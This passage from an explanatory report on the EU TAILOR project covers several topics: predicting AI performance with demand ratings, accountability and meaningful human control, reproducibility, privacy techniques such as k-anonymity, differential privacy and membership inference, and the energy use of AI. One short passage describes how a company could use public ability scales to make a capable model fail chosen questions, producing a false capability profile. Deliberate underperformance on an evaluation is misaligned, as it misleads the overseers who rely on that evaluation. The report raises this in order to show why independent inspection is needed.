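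The researchers trained an assessor to predict individual results from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text. The table gives each assessor's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

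| Information the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Full text, with a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Averages of word meanings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The demand ratings matched the fine-tuned language model on familiar tasks and beat it on unfamiliar ones. Once the questions had been rated, training took 4 seconds per model on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned assessor.

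The last column matters most for safety because accidents often happen in situations that nobody tested. The drop there was largest for models that reason step by step before answering. The figure fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for the older GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the mix of demands. If they are right, testers will have to keep adding harder questions as models improve.

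The 2025 preprint lists TAILOR among several funders, including Microsoft. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the work appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. TAILOR had ended 19 months earlier.

A high AUROC may also be less useful than it looks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of AI agents that fix software, warns that a predictor can score well just by telling hard issues from easy ones or weak models from strong ones. Those distinctions don't show whether a second attempt at the same issue would succeed. The paper recommends measuring AUROC within each issue and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. ADeLe's assessor uses only the question, so it can help someone decide whether to give a model a task but can't identify a bad attempt.

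Zhou and colleagues also point out that a dishonest company could use the public scales to choose which questions a capable model should fail, giving it a believable but false profile. To catch this, someone outside the company would need the power to inspect the model and demand answers.

### Who answers for a crash

In TAILOR's *Accountability*, Luciano Siebert of Delft and Francesca Pratesi describe accountability as a backward-looking kind of responsibility, in which a person or organisation has to explain and justify their past actions. They use Mark Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

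Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The possible actors include:

- the person in the car, who may have been unable or unwilling to supervise it;
- the manufacturer;
- the programmer who left out a necessary check;
- the maker of the sensor that missed the pedestrian;
- the tester who did not foresee the situation.

The forum could be a court, a regulator, a professional body or the public. If it were a regulator, the manufacturer would first hand over its driving logs and test records. The regulator would then ask why the car did not brake and whether the manufacturer had tested it in similar light. Finally, the regulator might impose a fine or order a recall. If the manufacturer only issued a press statement, it would be giving an account, but nobody could question it or impose a penalty.

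Siebert and Pratesi list the General Data Protection Regulation and the EU AI Act as examples of forums. This stretches Bovens's definition, since a law can't ask questions. The forum would be the court or authority that enforces the law.

With so many actors involved, everyone may agree that the group is responsible even though no single member can reasonably be held responsible. Ethicists call this "the problem of many hands". It exists without AI, but systems that learn make it worse because even their developers may be unable to predict or explain what the systems do.

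### Accountability gaps and meaningful human control

Siebert and Pratesi take two kinds of accountability gap from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. A public accountability gap exists when citizens can't get an explanation for a public agency's decision. A moral accountability gap exists when people become less able to understand an AI system's behaviour and explain it to one another. In TAILOR's roadmap, "accountability gap" instead means the difficulty of attributing harm to a person or group.

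Closing one gap can leave another open. After the crash, the manufacturer might be held liable and have to compensate the pedestrian's family. But if its engineers don't know why the car failed to brake, the family still won't have an explanation.

People can account for what an AI system does only if they have some knowledge of it and some control over it, which is why the Delft group is interested in meaningful human control. In TAILOR's *Accountability and Reproducibility*, Siebert defines this as the principle that AI systems should not make morally important decisions unless responsible people have appropriate control over them. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough. For example, a driver who is warned half a second before a collision is officially supervising the car but has no real chance to stop it.

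The principle therefore applies to design as well as to driving. Developers have to build systems so that people can answer for them later, instead of looking for someone to blame after an accident. This is easier when failures are predictable. If the manufacturer knows that its car misses pedestrians at night and tells the driver, it can fairly expect the driver to take over after dark. It is much harder to say what the driver should have done when the failures are random.

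The definition's weak point is the word "appropriate". It rules out the half-second warning, but a manufacturer can't use it to work out whether five seconds would be enough, or whether a driver who has had nothing to do for two hours can still react in time.

### What the EU guidelines require

The EU ethics guidelines set out four demands under accountability, which Siebert and Pratesi summarise.

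**Auditability.** Internal or external auditors should be able to assess an AI system's algorithms, data and design process. Companies don't always have to publish their business models or intellectual property. But if a system affects fundamental rights or safety, independent auditors should be able to examine it.

**Reporting of harms.** Organisations should assess, document and minimise a system's negative effects, and carry out impact assessments before and during its use. Siebert and Pratesi caution that such assessments can't foresee every consequence.

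**Documented trade-offs.** When two requirements conflict, developers should acknowledge the conflict, weigh the risk to ethical principles and record the reasons for their choice. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, they should not go ahead with the system in that form.

**Redress** means that people should have a remedy when things go wrong, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. The Council of Europe adds that remedies should be affordable and that people shouldn't necessarily have to start with legal action.

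The rule on trade-offs partly addresses a gap in TAILOR's roadmap, which describes conflicts between the dimensions without explaining how to resolve them. For example, developers might make a car less sensitive to obstacles so that it brakes for fewer plastic bags, but it would then miss more pedestrians. Under the guidelines, they would have to record how many more, explain why they accepted the risk, and abandon the design if they couldn't justify it. The rule sets no limit on that number, but it creates a record that a forum can later question and makes it harder for the company to claim that nobody made a choice.

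TAILOR's roadmap adds little to these demands. Most of the research it proposes under accountability concerns bias and disadvantaged groups, which overlaps with its work on fairness.

### Three levels of reproducibility

TAILOR put accountability and reproducibility in the same research task. Its roadmap, which cites a 2018 article by Odd Erik Gundersen, Yolanda Gil and David Aha, defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results from an experiment. It distinguishes three levels of reproducibility, which the SafeLife study can illustrate.

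| Level | Meaning | Example from SafeLife |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Repeating the same procedure with the same data and tools gives the same results | Another laboratory runs the original code and gets the same table |
| Results | A new study using the same methods supports the original results | Another laboratory trains new agents and again finds that more training does not reliably reduce side effects |
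| Inference | A replication or a new analysis of the original data leads to similar conclusions | Other researchers reanalyse the 13,000 episodes per agent and agree that medium rewards are the most dangerous |

In the study by Burden and colleagues, PPO's side-effect score fell from 0.324 to 0.241 between 5 and 10 million training steps. With 13,000 episodes for each agent, chance differences between boards can't explain a drop of that size, but chance differences between training runs might, because the same algorithm can learn different behaviour each time. The reported standard deviations measure the spread between episodes, not between training runs. Someone could therefore reproduce the published table exactly and still find no such drop after training the agents again.

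Even the first level is difficult to reach with commercial language models. Six of the 15 models in the ADeLe study belong to OpenAI, and nobody can repeat those tests once the company withdraws the versions the researchers used. The o1 models also ran with a setting that makes their answers vary, so a model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

### Whether reproducibility makes anyone accountable

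Siebert argues that reproducibility and accountability support each other. Reproducible systems are easier to review, and the logs that organisations keep for accountability help others repeat their results.

If investigators of the crash feed the car's sensor recordings back into its software and the software misses the pedestrian every time, they can rule out a random fault and test possible causes one by one. That is valuable evidence for a regulator. But the replay doesn't show whether the programmer, the sensor maker or the manager who approved the car for sale must answer for the death, so each could still blame the others.

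A failure does not have to be repeatable for someone to be held to account. A manufacturer that is legally liable for defects may have to answer for a crash that its engineers cannot recreate. Reproducibility helps a forum establish what happened, but the duty to answer comes from laws, contracts and job descriptions.

Traceability, which the Handbook treats as a related concept, comes closer to what a forum needs. It means documenting the data, processes and people involved in a system, from design to everyday use. Such a record could name the tester who approved the car for driving at night. A court might still have to decide whether the tester, the employer or both should be held accountable.

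## Protecting personal data and reducing AI's energy use

The driving logs that help a court reconstruct a crash also show where the car's owner has been. Under the EU's requirement on privacy and data governance, developers should protect personal data, including anything the system infers about its users, throughout the system's life. They should also check the quality of the data and control who can see it.

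### Why removing names is not enough

In an invented example, a hospital publishes four patient records without names.

| Record | Details as first published | More general details | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman, born 1961, postcode 56121 | Woman, born 1960–69, postcode 5612* | Asthma |
| 2 | Woman, born 1964, postcode 56127 | Woman, born 1960–69, postcode 5612* | Diabetes |
| 3 | Man, born 1973, postcode 56124 | Man, born 1970–79, postcode 5612* | Depression |
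| 4 | Man, born 1978, postcode 56121 | Man, born 1970–79, postcode 5612* | Depression |

Anna's neighbour knows her year of birth (1964), her postcode (56127) and that she was recently in this hospital. Only record 2 matches these details, so the neighbour learns that Anna has diabetes. Sex, year of birth and postcode are quasi-identifiers, details that can single out a person when combined, even without a name.

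*Re-identification Attack*, by Pratesi, Pellungrini and Monreale, describes a case from the 1990s. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by comparing hospital data that had names removed with a public voter list. Six people shared Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney later estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth identify 87% of Americans uniquely or nearly so.

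Removing names or replacing them with codes is pseudonymisation, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies to the result. It doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a company has a strong incentive to call its data anonymous. In TAILOR's *Respect for Privacy*, Marie-Christine Rousset, Tristan Allard and Francesca Pratesi describe anonymisation as removing any possibility of identifying a person, even with additional information. They concede that this is very hard to define formally or check by algorithm. IHE's *De-Identification Handbook*, a guide for healthcare software, says such absolute anonymisation is often impractical. The GDPR's recital is less strict and considers only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use.

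TAILOR's roadmap sets three tasks for privacy researchers:

- define privacy risks formally and detect them automatically;
- design anonymisation methods that withstand sophisticated attacks;
- build AI algorithms that respect privacy constraints by design.

### Hiding in a group

Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in response to attacks like the one on Weld. A dataset is k-anonymous if each person in it has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. The more general details in the table make the hospital's data 2-anonymous. Anna's neighbour now finds two matching women and can't tell whether Anna has asthma or diabetes.

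The two men are less well protected, because anyone who knows that one of them is in the data learns that he has depression without having to work out which record is his. A larger k wouldn't help if everyone in the group had the same diagnosis. Making details more general also makes the data less useful, because a researcher can no longer compare neighbouring postcodes.

### Adding noise to the answers

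With differential privacy, the hospital can keep the records to itself and publish only statistics, after adding random noise. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of their 2006 conference paper, give the definition. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results:

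Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ S)

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. The data holder chooses ε, and a smaller value gives stronger privacy.

Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. The true count is 100 with Anna and 99 without her. One person can change a count by at most 1, so Dwork and colleagues' rule is to add noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero.

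| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1 | 10 |
| Range for 95% of published counts | 97 to 103 | 70 to 130 |
| Largest change in any result's probability due to Anna | 2.72 times | 1.11 times |

At ε = 0.1, a reader of the published count learns almost nothing about whether Anna is in it, but the count could be 30 too high or too low, and the hospital may not be able to use it to plan its clinics. The same error would hardly matter in a count of 100,000. Small groups therefore lose the most accuracy, which is one way that privacy can conflict with fairness.

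The losses also add up. If the hospital answers ten questions about the same patients at ε = 0.1 each, the total privacy loss can reach 1. Without a limit on questions, someone could ask for the same count many times and average out the noise.

Differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about a person from facts about people in general. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a study that links smoking to lung disease. Someone who knows that Alice smokes can conclude from the study that she is at high risk, whether or not she took part.

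The US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Microsoft have all used differential privacy, according to Allard's *Differential Privacy*, and a 2020 survey counted more than 200 variants of it. Researchers had hoped that formal guarantees like these would spare data holders from having to test how much their data disclosed. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, find that the main privacy models may fail to protect people because of problems in their definitions, or may require unacceptable trade-offs. In the hospital example, the two men with depression illustrate the first problem, and the count that could be anywhere from 70 to 130 illustrates the second.

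### Protecting phone records in Tuscany

The Pisa researchers simulated an attack and protected the people at risk. In *PRIMULE*, Pratesi, Gabrielli and colleagues (2020) used 85 million call records from four weeks of November 2016, covering about 3 million phone customers in Tuscany. They wanted statisticians to be able to use the Sociometer, a program that sorts people in each municipality into groups such as residents, commuters and visitors.

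The Sociometer uses profiles of when people make calls. For example, a person who called from Pisa on three of the five weekdays would score 0.6 for that part of the week, regardless of how many calls they made each day. An attacker who knew when someone had been in Pisa could look for a matching profile.

PRIMULE first uses an earlier tool, PRUDEnce, which tests different assumptions about what an attacker might know and gives each person a risk score based on the worst case. PRIMULE then groups similar profiles and makes them indistinguishable, as in k-anonymity. The protected profiles stayed close to the originals, and the Sociometer still classified people well, especially residents.

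Pratesi and colleagues report that PRIMULE gives much better data quality and usefulness than a method based on differential privacy. However, differential privacy works whatever the attacker already knows, while PRIMULE guards against the kinds of knowledge its designers chose to simulate. Some of its advantage in accuracy probably comes from this weaker guarantee.

The preprint dates from August 2019, a year before TAILOR began, so the project didn't fund the work. TAILOR built on it, and the roadmap cites the preprint as an example of anonymisation that withstands attacks.

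### Checking a request before sharing data

Rousset's group in Grenoble worked on an earlier stage, when a company asks people for their data. In *Compatibility Checking Between Privacy and Utility Policies* (2021), Asghar, Bobineau and Rousset propose that people keep their data on personal servers and list what they want to hide, while the company lists what it needs. Both lists are database queries, so a program can compare them.

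For example, a household might not want its supplier to link the home's electricity use to the number of people living there. The supplier asks for six-hourly consumption in one query and the number of residents in another. Neither answer alone reveals the link, but the supplier could combine them.

The 2021 paper gives several sufficient conditions for a company's requests to be compatible with the household's wishes. Requests that don't meet them may still be harmless. The follow-up, *Identifying Privacy Risks raised by Utility Queries* (2022), shows how to detect conflicts from the wording of the queries alone, so a household can find a problem before it sends anything.

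*Explanation-based Tool for Helping Data Producers to Reduce Privacy Risks* (Asghar, Bobineau and Rousset, 2023), which acknowledges TAILOR's grant, presents an interface for the method called PrivEx. The paper demonstrates it with a scenario based on Irish smart-meter data. PrivEx first shows which requests conflict with which of the household's wishes, then illustrates the risk with made-up data. The household can refuse a request or negotiate, for example by offering daily totals instead of six-hourly ones.

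This fits the roadmap's aim of letting people control the data they share. But PrivEx can protect only what people think to list. A household that doesn't realise that its electricity use reveals when everyone is on holiday won't ask to hide it. The paper also describes a demonstration that didn't test whether ordinary households can write these queries or understand the warnings.

### When an explanation exposes people

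A company that never publishes its data can still reveal something about the people in it by letting others use a model trained on that data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker studies a model's outputs to guess whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This works because models often respond differently to records they were trained on. If a model was trained only on the records of an addiction clinic's patients, knowing that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that they had been a patient there.

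Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, in *Privacy Risk of Global Explainers* (2022), asked whether explaining a black box increases privacy risk. They trained random forests on two datasets and built two kinds of decision tree to imitate each forest. They then attacked both the forests and the trees and compared the share of training records that the attacks recognised. In preliminary results, reported without figures, the trees increased the risk.

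The table uses figures from the same researchers' *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (2025). It shows the share of training records in the income dataset *adult* that a standard membership attack recognised. The Pisa group also used this dataset to test LORE.

| Black box | Attacker's data | Attack on the black box | Attack on the explanatory tree |
|---|---|---|---|
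| Random forest | Randomly generated | 36% | 77% |
| Neural network | Randomly generated | 32% | 76% |
| Random forest | Similar to the training data | 67% | 72% |
| Neural network | Similar to the training data | 53% | 64% |

The largest increases came when the attacker knew almost nothing about the original data, which is the more realistic case. But these percentages don't count false alarms, so an attacker who guessed that everyone was in the training data would score 100%. In the first row, about 77% of the attacker's positive guesses were right for the forest and 79% for the tree, so the attack on the tree found more members but also wrongly flagged more non-members. How much better either attack is than guessing depends on how many of the tested people were in the training data.

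Local explanations from LORE were generally safer. They mostly exposed people about as much as the black box did, or less, although one attack on *adult* recognised 28 percentage points more records. The difference may arise because the researchers fitted the global trees to an expanded version of the real training data, whereas LORE uses artificial cases. The risk from local explanations grew as the attacker collected more of them, up to about 80.

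A hospital could explain individual decisions to patients and show the global tree only to auditors. That would reduce the risk, but the public would know less about how the system works. Under the EU guidelines, developers should justify and record this trade-off. Naretto and colleagues credit grants other than TAILOR's for both papers.

### Two meanings of sustainable AI

Under the EU's requirement on societal and environmental wellbeing, developers should examine the resources and energy a system uses, for example in training, and choose less harmful options.

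In TAILOR's *Sustainability*, Andrea Rossi, Andrea Visentin and Barry O'Sullivan, of University College Cork, follow the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe in distinguishing AI for sustainability from the sustainability of AI. The first means using AI for environmental goals, such as better weather forecasts that help wind and solar farms produce more power. The second concerns the environmental impact of AI itself. A single project can involve both. For example, a model that predicts demand at a data centre can let the operator switch off idle machines, but this benefits the environment only if it saves more energy than the model uses.

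Sustainability is the least documented of the six dimensions. The Cork researchers' chapter consists mostly of short definitions and includes no method for measuring energy use. The roadmap's passage on sustainability cites a 2021 policy report but no research papers, while its passage on privacy cites three. A later version of the chapter, TAILOR's *Societal and Environmental Wellbeing*, keeps the environmental text and adds brief entries on jobs, propaganda and emotional attachment to AI.

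### Estimating energy use and emissions

A common way to estimate the footprint of training a model takes two steps:

energy = number of processors × average power × hours × overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

The overhead accounts for cooling and other equipment in the building. Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 64 processors for ten days (240 hours). Each processor draws 0.4 kilowatts on average, and the building uses 20% more electricity than the processors do. Training uses 64 × 0.4 × 240 × 1.2, or about 7,370 kWh. At 0.3 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, it emits about 2.2 tonnes. On a cleaner grid, at 0.05 kg per kWh, the same energy use would produce less than 0.4 tonnes, so a laboratory should report both its energy use and its emissions.

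This estimate leaves out failed training runs, the manufacture of the processors and, above all, the use of the finished model. If each answer takes 0.5 watt-hours and users request a million answers a day, the model uses 500 kWh a day. After 15 days, it has used more energy than its training did.

### Ways to use less

One of the techniques the roadmap names for reducing energy use is quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. A model with 7 billion numbers takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The computer then has less data to move for each answer, which saves energy, though the rounding can make the model less accurate.

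In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. This training uses energy, so distillation saves energy overall only if people use the small model enough. If distillation took 1,000 kWh and cut the energy per answer from 0.5 to 0.1 watt-hours, a service that gives a million answers a day would save as much energy as the distillation used in two and a half days. A research group that needed only 10,000 answers would save 4 kWh, far less than the 1,000 kWh used.

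Learning from less data shortens training. If energy use is proportional to the number of examples, training on a tenth of them would cut the laboratory's energy use from 7,370 kWh to 737 kWh. The roadmap also mentions learning a task from one example or none. Models that can do this have usually had long and expensive training on other data, so the saving is greatest when many tasks share one model.

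The Cork researchers add power-aware computing, which can mean running processors more slowly. A slower processor draws less power but takes longer. If power falls by 30% and the job takes 20% longer, energy use falls by 16%.

### Efficiency and total energy use

These techniques reduce the energy needed for each training run or answer, but total use can still rise if people build and use more AI. TAILOR's 2022 roadmap attributed a large part of computing's carbon emissions to AI but gave no figure. In the Handbook's chapter on sustainability, the Cork researchers compare a huge data centre's power consumption to a small town's, but they give no total either.

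The roadmap's editors wanted AI to use less energy, but they also wanted much larger computing facilities for European academics, who had fallen behind companies. They argued that AI's environmental benefits would depend on such facilities, at least in the short and medium term. They proposed that developers judge systems partly by energy efficiency but set no limit on total consumption, so a laboratory could become more efficient every year while using more electricity.
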